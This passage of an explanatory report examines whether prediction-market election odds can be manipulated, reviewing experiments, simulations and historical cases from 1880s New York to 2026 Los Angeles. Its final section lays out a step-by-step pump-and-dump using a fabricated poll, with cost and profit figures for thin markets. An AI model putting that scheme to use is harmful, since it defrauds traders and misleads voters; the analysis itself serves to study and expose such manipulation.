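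The traders in that experiment had been told that a manipulator might be present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But each had only one free clue and couldn't buy another, and no better-informed trader could join. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a market that nobody else joins, as with many contracts on House seats, but not of the claim that manipulators attract informed traders. The evidence is also thin, because Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, and the same eight people traded in all 20 rounds of a session.

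The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance between outstanding bids and offers still gave some indication of the truth when the trade price gave none. The forecasters who earned the most paid attention to that balance, while those who earned the least followed the price. A manipulator who knew this could also place misleading orders.

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants act as managers who used market prices to make decisions. When manipulators were in the market, the managers underused the information in the prices. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation but there was none. Hanson and Oprea's argument requires traders to know about manipulators, but warning people about manipulation can also lead them to ignore a good price.

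### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer tested whether bettors undo a push in real racetrack betting pools. The odds on a horse in these pools depend on its share of all the money bet, so a large bet shortens them at once. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000, then cancelled them before the race at no cost. He compared each horse with another in the same race that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer's explanation is that some bettors took the large bet as a sign of inside knowledge and others didn't, so their reactions roughly cancelled out.

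According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect had gone within about 20. Much of the reversal was automatic, since cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds. The experiment tests whether other people follow a bet while it stands, but hardly tests whether they would trade against one that stayed in place. Racegoers are also unusual traders because they bet on similar races every day, probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, and learn who was right within minutes.

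### Pushing 817 markets on Manifold

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi selected 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In one group they bought "Yes" until the price had risen five points, in another they bought "No" until it had fallen five points, and in the third they placed no bets. They kept their bets in place and recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60. The third group provides an estimate of what prices would have done without a push, because with hundreds of randomly assigned markets in each group, news that raises or lowers individual prices should average out.

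The sample excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders, markets less than a week old, markets due to close within 30 days, and markets that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, or $2, to move by five points. The average market had 27 traders. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject, with 103 markets, followed by US politics with 50.

The main measure is the gap in average price between the markets pushed up and those pushed down, adjusted for starting prices. It began at 10 points.

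| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and only another 6% over the next three weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much faster reversion, and had chosen a sample large enough to detect a gap as small as three points after a week. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where earlier bets could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

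The estimates get less precise with time because news adds variation to every price. After 60 days, the gap between the two pushed groups could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 8 points. Comparison with the control group gives weaker evidence, since prices in the group pushed down were only 1.2 points lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The claim that pushes last for two months therefore rests mainly on comparing the two pushed groups.

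Prices reverted faster in busier markets. The next table shows how much of the push had been reversed after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample at the median for number of traders, total volume and number of comments. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Reversion where high or present | Reversion where low or absent | Probability of a chance result |
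|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 4% |
| Comments | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 10% |

Metaculus is a forecasting site whose users submit probabilities instead of trading. Only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart there, so that comparison is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The difference by total volume could easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign any of these features at random, so something else about busy markets, such as how much news they attract, could explain the faster correction. Still, all five differences are in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week.

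### Why the pushes lasted

Rasooly and Rozzi's own model helps explain why traders left so much of the push in place. In the model, each trader dislikes risk and has a limited amount of money and an opinion about the event's chances. After someone pushes the price up, every trader has a reason to hold fewer "Yes" shares or buy more "No" shares, so the price falls back. It falls only partway because a cautious trader bets only part of their money on a small advantage. The baseline simulation had 11 traders whose opinions ran evenly from 0% to 100%, and they had undone only 40% of a push from 50% to 55% once prices settled. With 61 traders, they had undone 82%.

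This leaves out the possibility that traders learn from the price itself. Rasooly and Rozzi call the weight they give it the learning rate, *λ*. A trader who starts with the belief *π* and sees the price *p* ends up believing

*λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*

Suppose a trader thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of winning and a manipulator has just pushed the price to 55%. With a learning rate of 0.4, the trader moves 40% of the way to the new price, to 52%. The contract now seems overpriced by three points instead of five, so the trader bets less against it. With a learning rate of 1, the trader accepts the new price and doesn't bet against it at all. In the simulations, long-run reversion fell from 40% with no learning to 33% at a rate of 0.4, 16% at 0.8 and zero when every trader had a rate of 1.

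An outside estimate should lower the learning rate, which would explain the faster reversion in markets that were also on Metaculus. Traders can similarly compare the price with regular polls in a Senate race, or with the other exchange's price when a contract is listed on both Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract on a turnout bracket in a safe House seat usually has neither, so a trader who knows nothing else about it may reasonably treat the price as the best evidence available.

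Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted partly because they were small. A move from 40% to 45% still looks plausible, but a jump from 40% to 90% with no news looks suspicious, and other traders may dismiss it. If they are right, a push of some moderate size would have the largest lasting effect. They haven't tested this, since nearly all their pushes were the same size.

Traders have less incentive to correct smaller pushes, since a push half the size offers only about a quarter of the profit. On Manifold, someone who reversed a 200-unit push in a market near 50% could expect to make only around 10 units, worth 10 cents, and had to wait months for it.

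### How far Manifold stands for Kalshi and Polymarket

That 10 cents is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to real money. During the experiment, Manifold users could turn their winnings only into charitable donations. They still valued these donations: when Manifold announced that it would cut the conversion rate by 90%, donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. Even so, 10 cents would not be enough to interest a professional trader.

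Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether cash affects reversion when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, less a 5% fee. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they pushed 110 of these markets up or down by four points, with an average bet of $15.72. They avoided the five-point jumps of their first experiment because its results were already public and more such jumps might have looked suspicious. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at 8 points, fell to 5.9 after a day and stood at 4.6 after six days, when about 42% of the push had gone. Manifold then closed these markets, which ended the experiment. Reversion was somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the cash markets were also busier. Among markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with cash and 51% with play money, so there is no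 sign that cash alone sped it up.

Most contracts on the 2026 midterms are lightly traded and have few participants, so they look more like Manifold's markets than like the market on the presidency. Traders also have little to gain from correcting them, since undoing a $100 push might earn about $5 before fees, with the money tied up until the election.

A more important difference is how prices form. Manifold's program keeps the new price until somebody trades, so undoing a push takes money. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a trader or a firm's software can restore the midpoint by posting a new bid and offer, which costs nothing until somebody accepts one. Pushes could therefore fade faster there than on Manifold wherever someone keeps quoting prices. In contracts that nobody quotes regularly, the last trade price could stay the same until the next trade. Manifold has bots too. They look for mispriced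 markets and do a large part of its trading, and the pushes lasted despite them.

The effect of a push in the largest markets is harder to predict. Rasooly and Rozzi's data show faster correction where there are more traders, which suggests that a push in a presidential market would fade quickly. Their model suggests that a push of the same number of points would last longer there, because undoing it would take a great deal of money and onlookers might believe that anyone who spent so much knew something. The answer probably depends on whether, as markets grow, the money ready to correct the price increases faster than the money needed to move it. Nobody has run the experiment at that scale. The closest test on a real-money political exchange, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf's 15 bets on the Iowa market in 2000, was far smaller.

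Both experiments may also understate what a determined manipulator could do. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market. A campaign supporter could buy again whenever the price fell, vary the size of the bets to look less suspicious, and post comments arguing that the new price was right.

### A simulated whale

Researchers can also study large markets by simulating them. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent-based model in which about 100 traders, each a small program that follows set rules, bet on an election. At each step, every trader receives a noisy signal of true public opinion, revises its estimate and bets according to its budget and risk tolerance. The price then rises or falls with net demand. The model also includes a whale, a trader with far more money than the others, who always values the contract at 60 cents even though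 its true value starts at about 50.

The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues also derived a simple formula for where the price settles. If the whale holds a share *ρ* of the money and values the contract at *W*, while the other traders on average hold the true value *η*, buying and selling balance at the price *m* where

(1 − *ρ*)(*η* − *m*) + *ρ*(*W* − *m*) = 0

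which gives *m* − *η* = *ρ*(*W* − *η*). The error in the price is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. A whale with 40% of the money who is 10 points too optimistic shifts the price by four points.

The 40% figure applies only to a whale who sincerely overestimates the contract by 10 points and bets accordingly. A manipulator can bet as if the candidate were certain to win, whatever they believe. By the same formula, doing so with only 10% of the money would raise a 50% price by five points.

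Well-informed traders' median return rose when the simulated whale was present, whatever its budget. This fits the first half of Hanson and Oprea's argument, that a manipulator gives informed traders a chance to profit. The simulation could not test the second half, that these profits attract new informed traders, because the number of traders was fixed.

Smart and colleagues then varied how much the ordinary traders copied the price, which they call herding and which works much like Rasooly and Rozzi's learning rate. With a whale holding 30% of the money, weak or moderate herding hardly slowed the recovery. When the traders ignored their own signals and looked only at the price, recovery was slower and the price swung back and forth. Stubborn traders, who revise their estimates slowly, also prolonged the error. In both models, some copying does little harm but total copying does serious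 harm. However, the models depend on similar assumptions, and neither is independent evidence of how real traders behave.

A simulation like this can show which conditions matter and how an error grows with a manipulator's budget, but not how often those conditions occur. Smart and colleagues checked their simulation by comparing its average errors, which ranged from 7 to 30 cents depending on the settings, with the differences between Polymarket's prices and *The Economist*'s election forecasts. The ranges were nearly the same, but they are so wide that many quite different models would match. The simulated market also has no fees and no gap between buying and selling prices, and its traders ignore the effect of their own orders on the price.

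The most generous assumption is that every trader gets a fresh signal of the truth at every step. Polls and news provide something like that in a presidential race, but traders in a House primary may go weeks without a poll, and a price can't return to the truth if nobody learns what it is. A whale also needs much less money to reach the same share of the market there. If all the other traders in a contract have $1,800 between them, a manipulator with $200 has the 10% share that gives a five-point error in the formula.

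## Recorded attempts to push election odds

Unlike researchers who push prices in experiments, people with a stake in an election choose when to act and have reasons to hide what they are doing. Economists have reconstructed a handful of their attempts from newspaper archives and trading records. In most of them, the odds returned to near their earlier level within minutes or days, but one trader held a presidential candidate's price down for hours in 2012. Motives are much harder to establish than price movements, and the largest bet in the record, on Donald Trump in 2024, may not have been manipulation.

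### Party money in New York, 1880–1944

Before scientific polls, American newspapers reported the odds from a betting market centred on Wall Street, where brokers, hotel keepers and party operatives bet openly on elections. Tammany Hall, New York City's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund to bet on elections, and Republicans on Wall Street reputedly raised money to do the same. In 1916, Democrats complained that their opponents were sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and so sway upstate farmers, who followed the New York betting.

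To find out whether attempts to push election odds worked, Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected 3,701 daily odds on 52 races for president, governor and mayor. They also searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation and found 46. In 19, the accuser said bettors were trying to move the odds away from their proper level. The other 27 concerned wash bets, which confederates made with each other for publicity, and bluffs, which bettors withdrew as soon as somebody accepted. Neither had much effect on the odds.

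Nobody recorded how much money went into each push, but moving the presidential odds can't have been cheap. By newspaper estimates, bettors wagered the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars on the 1916 presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Races for governor and mayor typically drew a little over a third as much betting as presidential races.

The table shows the Democrat's price around the alleged pushes, in points above or below its usual level in the same race.

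| Day | Push for the Democrat, presidential races | Push for the Democrat, all races | Push for the Republican, all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −1.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Day of the push | +5.9 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| 1 day after | +10.5 | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 days after | +4.2 | +5.4 | −1.0 |
| 3 days after | +6.5 | +6.1 | +1.8 |
| 5 days after | +2.2 | +4.6 | −2.1 |

Pushes for Republicans were small and mostly gone the next day. Pushes for Democrats in presidential races were larger and faded over several days. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the Democratic pushes lasted longer, with prices still 4.6 points higher after five days. They take this to suggest that manipulation had more lasting effects in local races. The evidence is slight, because only eight of the 19 accusations concerned state or local contests. Half of the accusations also came in the last four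 days before an election, so a push often had to last only a few days to reach voters before they voted.

Rhode and Strumpf had accusations but no confessions, and they say they can't tell whether anyone intended to manipulate the odds. Genuine news may have caused some of the movements. Bettors also had other reasons to back their party in public. Tammany's leader, Richard Croker, made highly publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan in 1900, apparently out of loyalty, although he preferred another candidate.

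The odds remained useful despite all this. Excluding even-money bets, the favourite won in almost four-fifths of the quotes, and Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical presidential betting markets*, call the presidential market fairly efficient. Local odds were probably less accurate than presidential ones. Betting a dollar on the favourite at every quote would have earned about 19% after commission in mayoral races and under 1% in presidential ones, though returns varied widely from race to race. In 1925 the Wall Street Journal warned that the odds were less reliable for offices below mayor, because people studied those contests less and bet little on them.

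### A party's email in Berlin, 1999

The motive is much clearer in the 1999 Berlin state election, when an email on the members' mailing list of the Free Democrats (FDP), a small liberal party, urged them to buy the party's contracts on an election market. The local newspaper Berliner Zeitung ran a daily column about the market. German parties that win less than 5% of the vote normally get no seats, so a small party gains if voters believe it is close enough to that threshold that a vote for it won't be wasted.

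Trading in FDP contracts rose after the email, but so did trading in every other party's contracts, so the rise can't be used to work out how many members followed the advice, how much they spent or how far they moved the price. Tsang and Yang cite research on the case as field evidence of attempted manipulation. The case is good evidence of the attempt but much weaker evidence that it worked. The organisers learned of the email only because a subscriber forwarded it to them.

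### Planned trades on the Iowa market, 2000

Rhode and Strumpf staged the only episode in which the motive is not in doubt. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them pushed prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets on 11 occasions between July and November. Other accounts count 15 bets because he traded in two markets at once on four of those occasions. He used the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back, so that the trades would be unrelated to the election.

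He traded $3,116 in all, about 2% of the volume in these markets. A typical push was $240 in the market on who would win the popular vote, about a quarter of an average day's trading there, or $120 in a smaller market on each candidate's share of the vote, nearly twice an average day's trading. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the pushes the best chance of lasting.

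Half an hour after a push, prices had moved by an average of 2.5 cents in the winner market and 0.3 cents in the vote-share market. Across all 11 pushes, contract prices rose about 4%. Half of that gain disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. The $3,116 was the total value of the trades, and the pushes cost much less.

Rhode and Strumpf also used the pair of markets to test whether other traders took the purchases as news about the candidate. Both markets depended on the same vote, so anyone who did should have traded in both. When the experimenter pushed the price in only one market, the price in the other hardly moved. The other traders seem to have recognised that the purchases carried no information.

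Some pushes had longer-lasting effects. Pushes made in both markets at once affected prices for about a day, perhaps because they looked more like trades by someone with inside knowledge. Pushes in the second half of the campaign raised prices by about 8%, and half of that increase remained after five hours, even though the market had grown by then. Rasooly and Rozzi found the opposite on Manifold, where busier markets corrected faster. Rhode and Strumpf suspect that newcomers who joined near the election were easier to fool, but with only 11 pushes the difference could be due to chance.

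### Two sell-offs on TradeSports, 2004

In 2004, TradeSports, an Irish exchange that preceded Intrade, ran the most influential market on George W. Bush's re-election. Rhode and Strumpf obtained its trading data for the weeks around two sudden falls in Bush's price. TradeSports confirmed that one investor had caused the fall on 15 October, when the price went from 54 to 10 in about three minutes.

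| | 13 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the selling | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Money traded | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Fall in Bush's price | 12.8 points | 44 points |
| Time until the price had recovered | About 45 minutes after the selling stopped | About 3 minutes after the selling stopped |
| Result if the seller had bought back at once | Gain of at most $1,635 | Loss of at least $2,736 |

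The larger fall reversed much faster. Rasooly and Rozzi's suspicion about implausible jumps would predict this, although two episodes can't confirm it.

Donald Luskin, a blogger for National Review Online, claimed that the sellers wanted to help John Kerry, and others suspected the financier George Soros. Both suspicions remained rumours. If the October seller wanted publicity, the rapid recovery in price didn't matter much, because the Wall Street Journal covered the episode. A full-page advertisement in the paper would have cost about $200,000, nearly ten times what the seller traded.

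### The Romney buyer on Intrade, 2012

The strongest case of a lasting push comes from the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied every trade in Intrade's market on the winner, using anonymous account numbers. One account, which they call Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney to win and Barack Obama to lose. It supplied about a quarter of all the money staked on Romney over the market's two years, and a third in the last two weeks.

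Trader B mostly placed large standing orders and let other people trade against them. On the afternoon of Election Day, the order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 and 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 first had to buy everything on offer up to that price, which by 7:30 that evening would have taken more than $100,000. Traders who could see that Obama was underpriced lacked the cash on hand to correct the price, and they could not send more to the exchange at short notice.

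Obama's price on Intrade stayed near 70 for several hours while it rose on Betfair, a British exchange that offered almost the same contract. Trader B spent more than $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30pm to hold the Intrade price. Trader B's orders stopped at about 9pm, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level. The trader came back about an hour later to support a much lower Romney price, and the gap opened again.

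It is less clear how much Trader B distorted the price before Election Day. In the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was usually 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair, but the whole gap can't be attributed to the trader, because moving money between the exchanges was slow and expensive, which would have let prices drift apart anyway. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that the trader distorted the price modestly for several days and more in the final hours.

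Trader B lost the entire $6.9 million stake because Romney lost. The expected loss was much smaller, between $1 million and $2 million, if Betfair's price was right and the trader overpaid by 5 to 10 points per contract. The account traded about 2.06 million contracts, each paying $10. By comparison, spending on the 2012 presidential race exceeded $2.6 billion.

Rothschild and Sethi considered several innocent explanations:

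- **Arbitrage between exchanges.** A trader exploiting the gap with Betfair would have bought Obama on Intrade, where he was cheaper. Trader B did the reverse.
- **Hedging.** A Romney bet would have protected someone who had bet against the stock market only if shares rose with Romney's chances. During the first debate, Obama's price fell by about five points and share prices slipped slightly as well.
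- **Sincere belief.** A bettor who thought Romney was underpriced should have bought on Betfair, where he was cheaper still. But Betfair was hard to use, especially for Americans, so Rothschild and Sethi could not rule this out.

That leaves political manipulation as the most plausible motive, though it is not proven. The trader could have hoped to keep up donations, morale and turnout. Rothschild and Sethi point out that the orders stopped almost exactly when voting ended in Colorado, which they describe as the last swing state to close its polls. But Nevada, another swing state, kept voting for an hour longer, which weakens this evidence. The trader's one-sidedness is also weak evidence, because 87% of traders in the same market never switched sides, which Rothschild and Sethi attribute largely to wishful thinking. Trader B stands out for the amount of money and the size of the standing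 orders. However, standing orders are also the cheapest way to build up a large position, so a sincere Romney enthusiast might have used them too.

### The French bettor on Polymarket, 2024

In October 2024, a few large Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump. Polymarket said the accounts belonged to a French national. Many observers suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the favourite, but the bettor said he was acting on private polling. Trump won, and the contracts paid out in full.

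The French bettor's purchases visibly increased the flow of money into Trump's "Yes" contracts. Tsang and Yang found that net new money in these contracts rose from about $100,000 a day at the end of September to almost $5 million on 3 October. Other traders responded by betting more on Kamala Harris. Over the month, the Trump market took in $176 million of net new money, so the French bettor supplied about a sixth of it.

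His effect on the price is harder to isolate. By Tsang and Yang's rough estimate of price impact in October, $30 million would have moved a 50% price by about 7.5 points if nobody had traded against him, but people did. Nobody can say how long the effect lasted, because campaign news and other large bets were also moving the price in those weeks.

The case tests how well onlookers can diagnose manipulation. The suspicious signs were the size of the bets, their single direction, the use of several accounts and the lack of any public news to explain them. A bettor with good private polling would show the same pattern. He would bet heavily on one side because he thought the price was wrong, and spread his bets across accounts so that others didn't notice and raise the price before he had finished.

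His winning bet on Trump is weak evidence that he was sincere, since a manipulator who backed Trump would have collected the same payout. Suppose an onlooker thought he was equally likely to be an informed bettor or a manipulator, and that informed bettors' candidates win 75% of the time and manipulators' candidates 55%. After Trump's victory, the onlooker should raise the chance that he was informed from 50% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.55), or about 58%. Trader B's loss in 2012 is likewise only weak evidence of manipulation.

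Comparing prices across exchanges, as Rothschild and Sethi did, would be a better test, since someone who only wants a profit should buy wherever the contract is cheapest. But few other exchanges could have taken $30 million. The bettor's own account is the most plausible because it fits the trades and nobody has shown that it is false.

### The Los Angeles primary, 2026

Kalshi cites a more recent example as proof that its markets resist manipulation. In the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a trader put more than $1 million into contracts on Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that, according to Kalshi's own analysis, the trades moved the odds for only nine seconds.

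Kalshi's nine-second figure measures how quickly the price recovered after a very large purchase. It doesn't show how far the price had moved, how close it came to its earlier level, or whether the trader bought everything at once. It also doesn't identify the trader or their motive, and someone who sincerely believed in Pratt's chances could have made the same bet. An outside analyst could look for the burst of trades in Kalshi's data but could not confirm that one person made them. The figure therefore depends on Kalshi's own account, and Kalshi has a commercial interest in the result.

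Even if the figure is exactly right, it comes from one of the busiest local contests of the year. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor* put trading in Kalshi's contract on the November winner at $51 million the morning after the primary. In a market that busy, professional firms can replace the orders a large buyer has used up within seconds, so a fast recovery is expected there and is little guide to a thinly traded House primary.

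A quick return to the earlier price is also reassuring only if that price was accurate. On the day of the primary, Kalshi put Pratt's chance of finishing second at 64%, but he finished third. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that the largest polls of likely voters had him third before the vote, while Kalshi and Polymarket both favoured him for second. Candidates with a 64% chance fail more than a third of the time, so this result alone is little evidence that the price was wrong. But if the price was too high, the market returned to an inaccurate price within nine seconds.

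Pratt's price could have been too high without any manipulation. In *Red Mirage, Blue Shift, Online Cope*, the researcher Renée DiResta argues that his supporters on X mistook his popularity there for popularity among voters, in a city where fewer than 15% of voters are registered Republicans. The share of likely voters who viewed him unfavourably rose from 28% in March to 57% in late May. DeFi Rate's *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race* similarly points to his celebrity and Trump's endorsement. Rothschild and Sethi found the same wishful thinking on Intrade, and it can keep a price wrong for weeks.

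Traders did better once there were votes to count. By the Friday after the primary, Kalshi's odds of Pratt advancing had fallen from 82% to 23%, although he still led the councilwoman Nithya Raman by 33,000 votes. Traders apparently expected, correctly, that the remaining ballots would favour her.

### Small contests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public cases from primaries and local races involve candidates who bet on themselves. Axios' *Kalshi suspends Democratic U.S. House candidate for bet on own primary race* (2026) reports that Klein, a Minnesota candidate, traded on his own House primary in October 2025. He paid a $539 fine and said he had been curious about how the market worked. Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* describes another candidate, whom Kalshi banned nine months after the newsletter first reported his bet. Kalshi says it has blocked dozens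 of political insiders from trading in recent months.

None of these cases shows that a candidate moved the odds to mislead anyone. The exchange punished these people because candidates may not trade on their own races, whatever the reason. But a $100 bet could have moved the odds in most small congressional markets. A candidate who wanted better odds to show donors could have placed that bet through a friend's account, and the exchange would have had little reason to investigate.

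A wrong price does not show that someone tried to push the odds. Kalshi's traders gave David Crowley little chance of winning the 2026 Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but he won. Polls had also shown him far behind, so the traders were probably following the polls.

The well-documented cases don't come from thinly traded markets. Rhode and Strumpf noted that the three markets they studied were all large and busy, with few possible outcomes and traders who held a range of opinions. They left open which of these features made the prices recover. A contract on turnout in a safe House seat sometimes has few possible outcomes, but it lacks the other features. Their conclusion that election odds are hard to manipulate for long may be sound for presidential races, but they had little evidence about contests this small.

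### Why the record is incomplete

Failed pushes are easier to notice than successful ones. The October 2004 selling showed up on the price chart as a 44-point drop and a recovery. Someone who bought a few contracts a day for a month would cause a gradual rise that looked like growing confidence in the candidate, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. If the price never fell back, the rise would look even more like a response to news.

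The way researchers find cases adds to the problem. They learned of the Berlin email because a recipient passed it on, and they could identify Trader B's orders because they had account-level data and a second exchange for comparison. Exchanges decide which data to share and which episodes to publicise, and Kalshi chose to publicise a push that failed. Rhode and Strumpf set aside two other alleged attacks on TradeSports because they happened during presidential debates, when real news was moving the price. This was sensible for measuring the effect of a push, but a manipulator who wanted a push to last would choose such a moment.

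Accusations are also unreliable because they can fall on honest bettors. The economics consultancy Brattle warns in *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) that relying on complaints from people who lost money produces many false alarms, because losers tend to think someone rigged the result. The French bettor attracted suspicion because he was conspicuous. A list of accusations will therefore include some honest bettors and miss some careful manipulators, and there is no good way to estimate how many of each.

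The other limit is that nobody can observe what the price would have been without the push. Most studies compare the price afterwards with the price just before, which works well over a few minutes but can mislead over days. Suppose a supporter pushes a candidate's price from 50 to 55 cents, and it settles back at 50 within a week. If the candidate's true chance fell from 50% to 45% during that week, the price appears to have recovered fully but is still five cents too high.

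Researchers can only partly reconstruct what a price would have been without a push. Rothschild and Sethi compared prices with Betfair, Rhode and Strumpf used the second Iowa market, and Rasooly and Rozzi used a control group of untouched markets. Each method needs something a small political contract usually lacks, such as a busy rival exchange, a closely linked contract or hundreds of similar markets assigned at random. In a House primary that trades on one exchange and has no recent poll, even someone who knew about a push could not tell how much of its effect on the price remained.

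## How a fabricated report moves a price

Trader B staked $6.9 million of their own money on Mitt Romney in 2012. A manipulator who invents a report can get other traders to supply most of the money instead. A manipulator seeking profit mainly needs buyers at a higher price, and those traders can be the buyers.

### Buy, publish, sell

Fraudsters have run this scheme for decades with penny stocks, the cheap and thinly traded shares of small companies, under the name "pump and dump". Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, describes how it carries over to election contracts:

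1. The manipulator buys "Yes" contracts on a candidate, a few at a time so that the price hardly rises.
2. They publish a false report that favours the candidate, such as an invented poll, and hope that a news outlet or a campaign repeats it.
3. Traders who believe the report buy, and the price climbs.
4. The manipulator sells to them before anyone exposes the report.

The scheme also works in reverse. Someone can buy "No" and then invent a gaffe or a bad fundraising figure.

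The sums are easy to work out for a market that uses the LMSR, the formula in which *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. Raising the price of "Yes" from *p* to *q* costs

*b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

and the buyer receives this many contracts:

*b* × (ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the right price is 20%. With that *b*, the price is about as easy to move as in the small congressional markets where $100 shifts it by 5 cents.

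| Step | Price | Contracts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator buys "Yes" | 20% to 25% | 288 | Pays $65 |
| Believers buy "Yes" | 25% to 45% | 898 | Pay $310 |
| Manipulator sells | 45% to 38% | 288 | Receives $119 |
| After the exposure, other traders buy "No" | 38% to 20% | 898 | Pay $643 |

The manipulator spends $65 and makes a profit of about $55. The believers paid $310 for contracts worth about $180, so their expected loss is $131. Of that, $55 goes to the manipulator, and the other $76 is the expected profit of the traders who bought "No" after the exposure.

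The manipulator can also earn that $76 themselves by buying "No" at 38% after selling, since they know before anyone else that the report is false. This takes far more money than the original purchase, and the money may be tied up until the election.

Greater depth multiplies every figure in the table by the same factor. With *b* at $100,000, believers must spend about $31,000 to raise the price by the same amount, and the manipulator spends $6,454 and makes about $5,500. Depth protects the price only if the believers' money doesn't grow with it. If believers spent the same $310 in the deeper market, the price would rise from 25% to about 25.2%. The manipulator would gain about $62 on 28,768 contracts, and a fee of 1 cent per contract would turn that into a loss.

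If nobody believes the story, the manipulator loses little. If no one else has traded, the program buys back the 288 contracts for the $65 they cost, less any fee. If other traders have returned the price to 20%, the contracts sell for about $51, a loss of about $13. With a possible gain of $55, the manipulator makes money on average if the story works more than about one time in five. This doesn't count fees, the work of faking the report or the risk of prosecution.

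Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which have no program that automatically buys contracts back. Before publishing the report, the manipulator can post offers to sell at, say, 40 cents, so that people who believe it buy directly from the manipulator. These offers limit how far the price rises, but they remove the risk of finding no bids later.

### Why a false report is harder to correct than a push

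When someone pushes a price with money alone, other traders still have their own information, and their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, an effect that Smart and colleagues' simulated election relied on. A false report gives everyone the same wrong signal, so their mistakes add up.

A false report also weakens the defences that work against trades meant to push the price. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on informed traders to correct the price, but the people who follow a race most closely are likely to see an invented poll first. Rasooly and Rozzi found signs that prices reverted faster where traders could compare them with an outside estimate. In a House primary, the invented poll may be the only outside estimate available.

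Traders' doubts about a report reduce its effect on the price but do not remove it. Suppose a genuine poll would justify a price of 45% in the example, and a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that the poll is genuine. The contract is then worth 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20, or 30 cents, to that trader, who will buy at any price below that. Even traders who are fairly sure the report is false may buy if they expect to sell to slower traders a few minutes later. A program that scans social media for poll numbers can buy within seconds, before anyone can call the pollster. A trader who correctly bets against the report at this stage may still see the price rise for days before the correction comes.

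How long a fabricated report distorts the price depends on how quickly someone can check it. A candidate can deny a false report of their withdrawal within minutes. Disproving a fabricated poll takes longer, because only the pollster holds the interview records needed to check it, and the candidate it favours has no reason to ask for them.

### The Median Strategies polls

On 13 August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published a fabricated poll that put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, her opponent in the November runoff. *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026) gives the claimed details: 560 voters, interviewed between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. That margin is correct for a random sample of 560, so it gave readers no reason to doubt the poll. The method section did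 look odd. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'* describes a three-page document with one sentence on how the firm had done the survey.

Median also invented polls for two governors' races. Its Nevada poll had the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, five points ahead. Its Wisconsin poll had Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in the Democratic primary, which Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

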